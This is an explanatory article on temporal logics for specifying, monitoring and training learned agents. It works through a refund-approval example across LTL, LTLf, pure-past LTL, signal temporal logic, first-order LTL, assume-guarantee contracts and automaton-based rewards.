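# Temporal logic specifications for learned agents and how to check them at deployment

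## How a formula is evaluated on an agent's trace

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements whose truth changes over time. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so that a rule like "no refund without an approval" becomes a formula that a computer can check against a record of events. Engineers have long used it to specify hardware and software. They now also use it to train and supervise learned agents, which are systems whose behaviour comes from training, such as robot controllers that learned by trial and error or language models that call software tools. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), it has become the dominant specification language for language-model agents.

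The logician Arthur Prior introduced temporal logic in the 1950s under the name "tense logic", mainly to clarify philosophical problems about determinism and human freedom, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999). In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli adapted a fragment of tense logic to proofs about programs, including those that should never halt, such as operating systems, in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Neither wrote about learned agents or deployment, so applying their logic to deployed agents extends their work.

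### What a trace records

An agent's trace lists what happened, in order, at numbered positions. A reinforcement-learning agent learns from a numerical reward a policy that assigns to each state of the environment a probability distribution over actions. When the agent runs, it passes through states s0, s1, s2 and so on, and *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic* (Alechina and Logan) evaluates formulas on that sequence. For tool-using language models, *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a framework for scoring how well such agents follow procedures, stores each step as the name of the tool, the arguments, the result and an index that starts at 0.

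A trace covers one run, and a formula is true or false of a single trace. Policies and language models usually involve chance, so the same agent can produce many traces from the same starting point. An agent satisfies a requirement outright only if every trace it could produce satisfies it. Nobody can list all the traces of a large language model, so checking at deployment mostly deals with one trace at a time.

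An agent is deployed when it goes into use, and d is the position of that moment in the trace. This position need not be 0, because a log can cover events both before and after deployment. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), for example, presents checking methods intended for the whole life of a product, from tests before release to audits of its logs afterwards.

### From a tool call to true and false statements

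Formulas contain basic statements, and something has to decide at which positions each statement is true. That is the job of the labelling function. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, a system that blocks or redirects an agent's tool calls, give an example about business travel. Company rules require a distance check before any booking and forbid flights on routes shorter than 500 km. Suppose the agent calls the distance tool for Toronto and Chicago, and the tool returns 700 km. The labels at that position are then:

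- checked_distance(Toronto, Chicago): true, because the agent made the call
- distance_small(Toronto, Chicago): false, because 700 km is not below 500 km
- booked_flight(Toronto, Chicago): false, because the call was not a booking

The first and third labels depend only on the call, while the second depends on its result. The route matters too, because without it one short distance would rule out flights on every route. Anand and colleagues also distinguish "the agent called the booking tool" from "the booking succeeded". Anyone who writes requirements for an agent has to make this distinction, since an attempted payment and a completed one are different events.

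These labels are easy to compute, but others require judgement. Alamdari and colleagues mention a rule that a service agent must greet the customer warmly. Their labelling function can use the whole history of inputs and outputs, and it can be a classifier, a unit test, human feedback or another language model. They prove that their checker's final verdicts are correct, assuming the labelling function is perfect, meaning that it assigns every relevant statement and never a wrong one. This is a large assumption when the labeller is a language model. If it mistakes a supervisor's question for an approval, a formula about approvals can be evaluated as true when it should be false, and the evaluation will not reveal the mistake.

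The rest of the discussion uses a smaller example, in which an agent issues refunds to customers and a supervisor approves the refunds. The trace begins before the agent is deployed.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | approval | nothing | deployment (d = 2) | refund | approval | refund |
| *approval* | true | false | false | false | true | false |
| *refund* | false | false | false | true | false | true |

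After position 5 there are no more refunds or approvals.

### The operators and their truth clauses

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the version of temporal logic that began with Pnueli's paper. "Linear" means that a formula concerns a single course of events, with no branching into alternative futures. A formula φ is either a basic statement p or has one of the forms ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ"), X φ and φ U ψ. The other connectives are abbreviations. For example, φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") stands for ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ), which is false only where φ is true and ψ is false.

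The notation σ, i ⊨ φ means that φ is true at position i of the trace σ. For a basic statement, σ, i ⊨ p holds when the labelling function makes p true at i. Negation and conjunction work as in ordinary logic, at the same position. The temporal operators have these clauses:

| Formula | Reading | True at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true at i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some j ≥ i, and φ is true at every k with i ≤ k < j |
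| F φ | now or later | φ is true at some j ≥ i |
| G φ | from here on always | φ is true at every j ≥ i |

F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ: something always holds if its failure never comes.

Pnueli left out operators for the past because the future ones sufficed for the proofs in the 1977 paper. Many requirements are easier to write with them, though, as Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2002), in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, point out. Their clauses mirror those for the future, except that the past has a first position:

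| Formula | Reading | True at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| Y φ | previous | i > 0 and φ is true at i − 1 |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ is true at some j with 0 ≤ j ≤ i, and φ is true at every k with j < k ≤ i |
| O φ | now or earlier | φ is true at some j with 0 ≤ j ≤ i |
| H φ | always so far | φ is true at every j with 0 ≤ j ≤ i |

On the refund trace, X *approval* is true at position 3, because there is an approval at 4. Y *approval* is true at 1 and 5. H ¬*refund* ("no refund so far") is true at 0, 1 and 2, and false from 3 onwards. The formula ¬*refund* S *approval* ("there has been an approval, and no refund since") is true at 0, 1 and 2, false at 3, true again at 4 and false at 5.

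In these clauses, F, G, O and H all include the current position, as is common in computer science. Prior's original operators exclude it, so his "it was the case" meant strictly earlier. The difference can change a verdict when a supervisor and an agent act within the same step of a log. An approval at the same position as the refund satisfies O *approval* but not Prior's version.

### Evaluating the refund rule

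The formula G(*refund* → O *approval*) means "every refund has an approval before it or with it". Because of the outer G, it is true at position 0 exactly when *refund* → O *approval* is true at position 0 and every later position. This conditional is true at positions 0, 1, 2 and 4 because there is no refund at any of them. There is a refund at position 3, where O *approval* is true because of the approval at position 0. There is another at position 5, where the approval at either 0 or 4 is enough. No refunds follow, so the requirement holds at position 0.

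This rule may be weaker than a company wants, because a single approval covers any number of later refunds. The only approval covering the refund at position 3 came before deployment. If each refund needs its own approval, the labels must identify which refund each approval is for, as the travel labels identify a route.

The calculation also shows that temporal operators in general move the evaluation point, the position at which a formula is judged true or false. G moved it from 0 to each later position in turn, and O moved it from position 3 back to 0. So a formula has a truth value on a trace only for a given starting position. For example, the bare statement *approval* is true on the refund trace at position 0 and false at the deployment moment.

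By convention, evaluation usually starts at position 0. Pnueli identified the "absolute present" with the initial state of the program, so a formula without temporal operators describes that state. Manna and Pnueli later tied validity to the initial state of the computation in *The anchored version of the temporal framework* (1989), and named this as the main difference from their earlier versions. Alamdari and colleagues use the same convention for language models. When they say that a trace satisfies a formula without giving a time, they mean at position 0.

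Position 0 is a natural choice for a program, which starts there, but for a learned agent it is only where the record starts, and the choice can matter. Anand and colleagues write their distance-check rule with W, "weak until", where φ W ψ means that φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does. The refund rule in the same style is ¬*refund* W *approval*, "no refund until there is an approval". At position 0 of any trace, this agrees with G(*refund* → O *approval*), because both formulas forbid only refunds before the first approval. Laroussinie and colleagues call such a pair initially equivalent. At position 2, the deployment moment of the refund trace, the formula with O is still true, but the one with W is false because the next refund comes at 3 and the next approval only at 4.

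Some textbook definitions leave the evaluation point implicit. Alechina and Logan define truth for a whole path, so F φ is true of a path if φ is true of some suffix of it. This gives the same result as evaluating the formula at a position in the full trace if the formula has only future operators. But if it has past operators, dropping the start of the trace would remove the approval that O *approval* depends on, so the definition has to keep the whole trace and a position in it.

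### Traces that end, and two kinds of requirement

The clauses for LTL assume that a trace never ends. At the last position of a finite trace, X φ would refer to a position that does not exist. The assumption suits operating systems, but agents usually finish. In the travel example, the agent makes a final call named "done". *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) turns a terminating run into an infinite one by repeating its last state forever. That works when a position describes a lasting state, such as the values of a program's variables, but not when it records an event. Repeating position 5 of the refund trace would mean endless refunds. The refund rule would still hold, but F G ¬*refund* ("from some point on there are no refunds") would become false. Adding empty positions after the last event avoids this problem. The alternative to extending the trace is to use LTLf, a version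 of LTL for finite traces, as both *MENTOR* and *AgentLTL* do.

Requirements also differ in how a violation can appear in a trace. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for the two basic cases. Informally, a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually does.

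A property is a safety property exactly when every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, which Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls a bad prefix. The refund rule is a safety property because if an agent issues a refund at position 1 with no approval at position 0 or 1, the trace violates the rule, and an approval at position 2 can't change that.

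Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one that every finite trace can be extended to satisfy. An example from Elkoussy and Perez is G(*search* → F *cite*), "every search is eventually followed by a citation". However long an agent has gone without citing anything, it might still do so at the next step, so Elkoussy and Perez evaluate such formulas only after the run ends.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. The formula ¬*refund* U *approval* rules out a refund before the first approval (safety) and guarantees that an approval comes (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the argument can be stated in terms of traces. Given a property P, call a finite prefix bad if no continuation of it satisfies P. The traces with no bad prefix form the safety property.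 The traces that satisfy P, together with those that have a bad prefix, form the liveness property. Every finite prefix can be extended to a trace in this second set, because it either has a continuation that satisfies P or is already bad. A trace in both sets has no bad prefix, so it satisfies P.

The split matters in practice because an agent that does nothing satisfies the refund rule. Anand and colleagues found the same problem in travel booking, where an agent that checks the distance and then stops breaks neither the rule about checking nor the rule about short flights. They therefore add a formula of the form F(*booking succeeded*) for the requested route, and their system blocks the "done" call until the booking succeeds.

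## The languages used to state requirements

The refund rule depends only on the order of events. Companies also have rules about deadlines, amounts, individual orders and the duties of other people, and no single temporal logic handles all of these well. The examples below still use the refund agent, so that the formulas show what each language adds.

### LTL and LTLf

In LTL with only future operators, "no refund before an approval" becomes

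(¬*refund* U *approval*) ∨ G ¬*refund*

where ∨ means "or". This is ¬*refund* W *approval* written without W, so it is initially equivalent to G(*refund* → O *approval*). Such a pair always exists: as Lidell and Piterman (2026), in *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA*, point out, an algorithm by the logician Dov Gabbay turns any LTL formula with past operators into an initially equivalent one without them. So past operators add no expressive power at position 0, though they can make formulas much shorter.

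LTL suits agents that run indefinitely. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of a robot in an office building. It must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room while others are using it, and visit the break room at least once:

G F *office1* ∧ G F *office2* ∧ G(*busy* → ¬*conference*) ∧ F *breakroom*

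G F *office1* means that at every position the robot is visiting office 1 or will visit it later, so the visits never stop. Without the brackets after the third G, the clause would mean only that if the room is busy forever, the robot is not in it at the current position.

LTLf suits sessions that end. If the agent must confirm each refund to the customer before the session is over, the formula is G(*refund* → F *confirmation*).

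Anyone using LTLf must also choose between a strong and a weak version of "next". At the last position, where no next position exists, X φ is false under the strong version and true under the weak one. Suppose a company requires a log entry immediately after each refund, written G(*refund* → X *log*). A session that ends on a refund violates this rule under strong next but satisfies it under weak next. Elkoussy and Perez use the strong version in AgentLTL.

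### Pure-past LTL

Pure-past LTL keeps only the past operators and judges a formula at the latest position of the trace. The refund rule becomes H(*refund* → O *approval*). The duty to confirm has a past version too:

¬(¬*confirmation* S (*refund* ∧ ¬*confirmation*))

This means that no refund is still waiting for its confirmation. At the end of the session, it has the same truth value as the LTLf formula. At any earlier position, it shows whether the agent has a confirmation outstanding.

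Any LTLf formula can be translated into pure-past LTL, and vice versa, because the two languages express exactly the same properties of finite traces. *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) builds on this known result. The languages differ in the length of their formulas and the size of the checker.

A checker for either language can be a deterministic finite automaton, which moves from one state to another as it reads each new set of labels. For a past formula, the state needs only one bit for each part of the formula. For example, O *approval* is true now if there is an approval now or if O *approval* was true one step ago. A past formula with n parts therefore needs at most about 2ⁿ states. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) gives a doubly exponential worst case for LTLf, roughly 2 to the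 power 2ⁿ states. With n = 5, these bounds are 32 states for the past formula and more than four billion for the LTLf formula.

Artale and colleagues proved that neither language always gives the shorter formula. In terms of an agent, suppose there are n + 1 permission switches, p₀ to pₙ, and the property is that at some later position all the switches are set as they were at the start. In pure-past LTL this can be written as

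O(Y *true* ∧ ⋀ᵢ (pᵢ ↔ O(¬Y *true* ∧ pᵢ)))

where ⋀ᵢ joins one clause per switch with "and", and ↔ means "has the same truth value as". The formula ¬Y *true* holds only at position 0, so O(¬Y *true* ∧ pᵢ) recovers the initial setting of switch i. The length grows in proportion to the number of switches.

The length of an LTLf formula for this property must grow exponentially in n. An LTLf formula depends only on the current position and later ones, so putting F in front of a formula for this property gives one that means some two positions have the same settings. Artale and colleagues show that any automaton for this second property needs a number of states doubly exponential in n, because it must distinguish between the possible sets of settings that have already occurred. An LTLf formula of length m always has a nondeterministic automaton with at most about 2ᵐ states, so m must be exponential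 in n.

Reversing time gives a property that is short in LTLf but exponentially long in pure-past LTL, namely "some earlier position has the same settings as the last one". Pure-past LTL is often the natural choice for guardrails on tool calls, which check before each call whether the record so far permits it. The past form also covers a large class of rules, since every formula in the standard safety fragment of LTL is equivalent to one of the form G α, where α contains only past operators.

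### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, adds clock time and quantities. Its basic statements are comparisons, such as *speed* ≤ 10, and its temporal operators have time intervals. With time in seconds, G(*refund* → F[0,60] *confirmation*) requires a confirmation within a minute after each refund. Events such as refunds first need a numerical form, such as a signal that is 1 during a refund and 0 otherwise.

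STL formulas have ordinary truth values, and they also have a numerical degree of satisfaction called robustness, written ρ. A positive value means that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative value that it violates it. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, and *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) give these rules:

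| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x(t) − c |
| x ≤ c | c − x(t) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ) at t |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) at t |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ) between t + a and t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ) between t + a and t + b |

A delivery robot has a speed limit of 10 km/h and, for this example, a minimum speed of 5 km/h. A sensor records its speed once a second.

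| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 6 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| ρ(*speed* ≤ 10) | 4 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| ρ(*speed* ≥ 5) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| ρ of both, joined by "and" | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

At time 0, G[0,3](*speed* ≤ 10) has robustness −2, the smallest value in the row for ρ(*speed* ≤ 10), because the robot exceeded the limit by up to 2 km/h. Over the shorter window G[0,1], the robustness is 1. F[0,3](*speed* ≤ 10) has robustness 4, because the robot was 4 km/h below the limit at its slowest.

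The robustness number roughly measures how far the signal could shift before the verdict changed, as *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) explains. This makes it useful for training, because a robot that breaks the limit by 2 km/h scores better than one that breaks it by 20. But it doesn't reflect how long a violation lasts, so a robot that exceeds the limit by 2 km/h for one second gets the same score as one that does so all day. When "and" joins a speed requirement and a distance requirement, the score is the smaller of their two numbers, and which one is smaller depends on the units. At exactly 10 km/h, both *speed* ≤ 10 and its negation have robustness 0, so the number doesn't show which one is true. *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2020) describes this boundary problem.

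### First-order LTL

In the refund rule so far, one approval covers refunds for any order. First-order LTL adds variables and quantifiers, and the rule becomes

∀o ∈ *orders*. (¬*refunded*(o) W *approved*(o))

or "for every order o, no refund of o until there is an approval of o".

AgentLTL, which Elkoussy and Perez published in July 2026, uses a fragment of this language. A function extracts a finite list of values from the trace, such as the order numbers in the tool calls, and the checker evaluates one copy of the formula for each value. Suppose the approvals at positions 0 and 4 of the refund trace are for orders A and B, while the refunds at 3 and 5 are for A and C. The copies for A and B are true, because A was approved before its refund and B has no refund. The copy for C is false, because C was refunded without approval, so the agent broke the rule. G(*refund* → O *approval*) is still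 true of this trace, because it doesn't check whether the approval and the refund are for the same order.

On any one trace, the quantifier only abbreviates a list of formulas joined by "and", but it lets authors write the rule before they know any order numbers. Elkoussy and Perez also use quantifiers to require that every entity in an agent's final answer appeared in some tool result, which helps to catch answers the agent gives from memory. A refusal that mentions no entities meets this requirement automatically.

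The formal definitions in these languages need careful reading. In AgentLTL, Called(t) is true if the agent called tool t anywhere in the trace, regardless of the evaluation point. G(Called(*search*) → F Called(*cite*)) is meant to require a citation after every search, but it is also true of an agent that cites first and searches afterwards. AgentLTL has separate predicates for order, but these can also give unexpected results. Before(*approve*, *refund*) is false if either call is missing, so an agent that rightly issues no refund would fail it. User-defined predicates, which take the position as an input, avoid both problems.

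### Assume-guarantee contracts

Some requirements depend on people or systems that the agent does not control. An assume-guarantee contract states an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. A run satisfies the contract if it satisfies the formula "assumption → guarantee".

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) apply this idea to tool-using agents with a system called ContrAgent, released in September 2026. They write both parts in LTLf with numeric comparisons of values such as amounts and call counts. The agent's side covers its calls and their arguments, while the environment's side covers tool results, user input, permissions and other agents' actions.

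In their refund example, the guarantee requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and limits each refund to 42 dollars:

(¬*refund* U *approval*) ∧ G(*refund* → *amount* ≤ 42)

The assumption is "true", so it places no requirements on the environment. Suppose an approval has occurred and the agent proposes a refund of 50 dollars. The comparison *amount* ≤ 42 is false, and no later action can correct the violation, so ContrAgent blocks the call before the refund goes through. STL would give a margin of −8, but here the result is only true or false, so refunds of 43 and 5,000 dollars fail in the same way.

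Another contract assumes that a policy service provides valid authorization data and guarantees that the agent stays within the authorized limit. If the data are invalid, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent, which helps an operator find the fault.

Dividing a requirement this way takes care. The U in the 42-dollar contract makes the agent responsible for an approval arriving at all, even if a human supervisor gives the approvals. Moving F *approval* into the assumption would remove that responsibility, but a completed run with a refund and no approval would then break the assumption, and by Xiao and colleagues' definition the agent would have violated nothing. Replacing U with W in the guarantee is safer because the agent then need not obtain an approval but still cannot issue a refund without one.

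### From policy text to formulas

Most company policies exist as ordinary text, and people increasingly use language models to translate them. In ContrAgent, the translation of "Do not refund an order until a supervisor has approved it" would go as follows:

1. Lift: a language model writes a formula with placeholders, such as ¬p₁ W p₂.
2. Ground: a program binds p₁ to a call of the refund tool and p₂ to a recorded approval.
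3. Translate back: the system turns the finished formula into English, and a person compares it with the policy.

Grounding can fail even when the formula has the right structure. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tested the steps separately on three new datasets. The best system translated every sentence correctly when given the placeholders, but accuracy fell to between 46% and 60% when the test included all the steps. In a simulated warehouse, where "glass for alcoholic beverage" had to become *wine_glass*, the best model grounded only 34% of the basic statements. The strongest model in these grounding tests, GPT-4.1-mini, is far behind current models, so the figures are better evidence of which step is hard than of present accuracy.

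Newer models still make logical mistakes. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 software requirements to six models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and judged 450 formulas by hand. The models' success rates on a single attempt ranged from 63% to 83%. The models correctly translated one requirement, which allowed a manual override except under two conditions, only 17% of the time. They tended to write that the override is allowed if neither condition holds, which doesn't forbid the override when one of the conditions does hold. The same mistake would turn "no refunds on frozen accounts" into "refunds are allowed on accounts that are not frozen".

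The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. For the rule that only the person who started a call may talk and others may only listen, many formulas covered just the talker or just the listeners. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a timing error in which a formula by GPT-4o required an output to be set immediately when a system entered a certain mode.

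Sometimes the text of a requirement is ambiguous. "No refund until there is an approval" leaves open whether an approval must eventually come, as U requires and W does not. Translating the formula back into English may not help, since the same sentence fits both. A reviewer can instead decide whether a session with no refund and no approval is acceptable, because that session satisfies the W formula and violates the U formula. The benchmark by English and colleagues includes a satisfying and a violating trace for each formula, which allow this kind of check. Xiao and colleagues had people inspect their contracts before use and left the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

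### What the languages cannot express

However good the translation, LTL cannot express some requirements, such as "the agent reports its status at every even-numbered position" when the agent may or may not report at odd-numbered positions. Automata can express this requirement, and Manganaris and colleagues note that automata are strictly more expressive than LTL. LTLf and pure-past LTL have the same limit as LTL.

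LTLf also cannot express the office robot's endless rounds. On a finite trace, G F *office1* is true exactly when the robot is in office 1 at the last position. G F *office2* likewise requires it to be in office 2 at that position, so no finite trace satisfies both formulas. An extension called LTLf+ can express such requirements by applying LTLf formulas to the finite beginnings of an endless trace. For example, it can require that infinitely many of these beginnings satisfy a formula. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) shows how to translate all of LTL into LTLf+.

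A pure-past formula covers only the record up to the point of evaluation, so mid-session it can express that a confirmation is outstanding but not that one will come. STL can express deadlines and quantities but has no variables for individual orders. AgentLTL has such variables, but they range only over values in the trace, so "every complaint receives an answer" can be true while a customer whose complaint was never logged is still waiting. Elkoussy and Perez note that their current set of constraints does not cover timing, privacy or coordination between agents.

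ContrAgent's contracts cover only behavior visible in tool calls, so a harmful message in free text needs a separate check. All these languages describe properties of a single trace, so if each customer's case is a separate run, none can require an agent to treat two customers alike when they differ only in nationality. That requirement is a hyperproperty because it compares traces.

The languages also have no built-in way to refer to the deployment moment, d. Past operators can identify position 0, because it is the only position where Y *true* is false, but d is a position like any other unless the labelling function marks it.

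## How a formula becomes a training objective

A formula gives one verdict on a whole trace, but a reinforcement-learning agent learns from a number at each step. This number usually comes from a reward function r(s, a), which depends only on the current state s and the action a. Such a function cannot express "get an approval, then issue the refund" if the state does not record the approval.

Suppose the state shows only that a customer is waiting. The state is then the same before and after the approval, so r has to give the same reward for a refund in both cases. If r rewards refunds, the agent can skip the approval. If it doesn't, the agent has no reason to issue the refund. Rewarding approvals as well doesn't help, because the agent can earn the two rewards in either order. The tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the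 example of a robot that must go somewhere and come back. At any point on the route, the right direction depends on whether the robot is on its way out or back, which its position does not show.

A designer could add a flag for "approved" to the state by hand. The standard construction does this systematically by deriving from the formula what the agent has to remember.

### From formula to automaton to reward

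As an LTLf formula, the task is F(*approval* ∧ F *refund*). A deterministic automaton with three states can check it:

| State | Meaning | Approval only | Refund only | Both at once | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | no approval yet | q₁ | q₀ | q₂ | q₀ |
| q₁ | approved, refund still to come | q₁ | q₂ | q₂ | q₁ |
| q₂ | task done (accepting) | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |

Adalat and Belardinelli (2026), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, draw the same automaton for an equivalent formula. Training then works as follows:

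1. Replace the agent's state s with the pair (s, q), where q is the current state of the automaton. The pairs form the "product" of the environment and the automaton.
2. When the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state s′ with its usual probability. The labelling function labels s′, and the automaton moves according to those labels.
3. Pay a reward of 1 when the automaton enters q₂, and 0 otherwise.
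4. Run any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on the pairs.

Now a refund earns the reward in q₁ but not in q₀. Suppose the supervisor always approves, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Starting in q₀, an agent that asks and then refunds gets 0.9. An agent that refunds, asks and refunds again gets 0.81, so training favours asking first.

The difference is small because the formula doesn't forbid an early refund, which only delays the agent. The stricter formula ¬*refund* U (*approval* ∧ F *refund*) forbids it. Its automaton has a fourth state, a trap that it can't leave. A refund in q₀ moves the automaton into the trap, and the agent can then no longer get the reward. Some designers reward every change of automaton state. *LANTERN* (2026) describes this option alongside rewarding acceptance. These designers have to exclude the move into the trap, or the agent would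 get a reward for breaking the rule.

The finished policy chooses actions on the basis of both s and q, so the automaton has to keep running after training ends.

For tasks that never end, *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) uses a type of Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if its run on that trace keeps returning to accepting states forever. The size of a fully deterministic automaton for an LTL formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. The paper's automaton is only singly exponential for formulas with no U inside a G, but it contains jumps that the labels don't determine. For F G *a* ("from some point on, always *a*"), the jump marks the guess that this point has come, and the agent learns when to jump as it would learn any other action. The program tracks the current pair of environment and automaton states and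 never builds the full product. Under certain assumptions, the policy that earns the most reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

### Rewards before the task is done

A reward that comes only on acceptance can be very rare. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so if the task has many steps, it may never complete them all and never learn that doing so earns a reward. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest more frequent rewards, such as the negative of a warehouse robot's distance from its target.

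Robustness, the degree of satisfaction in signal temporal logic, also gives partial credit. But it depends on the formula's whole time window, so its exact value is unknown during an episode. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore use an interval that must contain the final value. Suppose the delivery robot, with readings of 6, 9, 12 and 8 km/h and the requirement G[0,3](*speed* ≤ 10), has a top speed of 15 km/h. After two readings, the final robustness is between −5 and 1. After the third, it is between −5 and −2, so the robot has certainly violated the requirement. After the fourth, it is exactly −2.

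Adalat and Belardinelli build graded rewards from LTLf instead. They give each basic statement a value between 0 and 1, and "not" turns v into 1 − v. "And", F and G work as they do for robustness. In the Cartpole environment, where a cart balances a pole, the statement *balanced* has value 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as the tilt reaches 0.209 radians, about 12 degrees. A program called a quantitative reward monitor stores the running values and gives a reward at every step. If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor replaces all rewards for the rest of the episode with zero or a fixed penalty.

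They compared these monitors with Boolean monitors, which give a reward only on acceptance, and with the reward functions that came with 12 standard environments. They measured task completion, a score computed at the end of each episode and never shown to the agent, and averaged it over all of training. Half of the results are below.

| Environment | Original reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
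|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments, though often narrowly. The exception was Frozen Lake, a small grid. Adalat and Belardinelli note that distance to the goal can mislead in such grids because it ignores obstacles. The original reward still beat the quantitative monitor in nine environments, so the formulas did not generally replace careful reward design. The task-completion measure may also favour the quantitative monitor. In Cartpole, for example, it averages the same two quantities that this monitor rewards.

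The published rules also mishandle order. The monitor's value for F is the highest value so far, and its value for "and" is the smaller of the two current values. If the formula is F(*approval* ∧ F *refund*), with an approval at step 1 and a refund at step 2, then *approval* is 1 and F *refund* is 0 at step 1, and the values are reversed at step 2. The conjunction is 0 at both steps, so the agent gets no reward for doing the task correctly. If the refund comes first, F *refund* is already 1 when the approval arrives, and the agent gets the full reward. The three-state automaton is safer for tasks that depend on order.

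### What training cannot guarantee

When later rewards count for less, some algorithms guarantee that the learned policy will very probably be close to the best one after a number of steps that can be calculated in advance. Jothimurugan and colleagues explain why no algorithm can guarantee this for infinite-horizon formulas in general, or even for one as simple as F *approval*.

One obstacle is the discount factor γ, the number that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Suppose the refund agent can either make a request that has a 50% chance of immediate approval and a 50% chance of permanent refusal, or join a queue where approval comes with probability ε at each step. The queue is the better choice for F *approval*, because approval is certain to come eventually. But if the reward is 1 for every step after the approval, the request earns more on average whenever ε is below (1 − γ)/γ,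 which is about 1% for γ = 0.99. A γ closer to 1 would fix this case, but the designer would have to know ε to choose it. The tutorial cites a proof that for some infinite-horizon formulas, no discounted reward works in every environment.

Dropping discounted rewards doesn't remove the difficulty. In another example from the tutorial, again restated in terms of refunds, an agent can keep asking supervisor A or permanently hand the case to supervisor B. In one version of the environment, A never answers and B answers each request with a probability of one in a million. In the other version, these probabilities are swapped.

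| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A answers a request | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Chance that B answers a request | 0.000001 | 0 |
| Chance of ever getting an approval from A | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of ever getting an approval from B | 1 | 0 |

Changing two probabilities by one in a million turns the best policy into one that always fails. An agent that trains for a few thousand steps will almost certainly see no answer from either supervisor, so it can't tell the versions apart. It will learn the same policy in both, but no policy is close to the best in both. More training doesn't solve this, because for any fixed number of steps, a small enough probability causes the same problem.

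A deadline solves this problem. If the approval must come within 1,000 steps, even the right supervisor has only about a 0.1% chance of answering in time. The best policy still differs between the two versions, but choosing the wrong one now lowers the probability of satisfying the formula by at most 0.1 percentage points. With a fixed horizon of H steps, the reward can also match the formula exactly if the agent receives 1 after H steps when the trace satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise.

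*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) shows that the guarantee is possible for formulas that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. The refund rule doesn't qualify on an endless trace, because an agent that has had no approval could still break it at any later step. If every session ends within a known number of steps, the rule qualifies.

These results concern the worst case, and extra knowledge can restore the guarantee. For example, if the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, a few thousand unanswered requests are strong evidence that a supervisor never answers. *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* describes another approach, which is to split an endless task into finite ones, train a policy for each and verify that together they satisfy the whole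 formula.

### Specifications that are too coarse

Even with a finite horizon, a correct formula can be a poor guide for learning. For example, a target region might include a spot from which the agent can't continue. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2026) presents AutoSpec, a system that looks for such problems and rewrites the specification.

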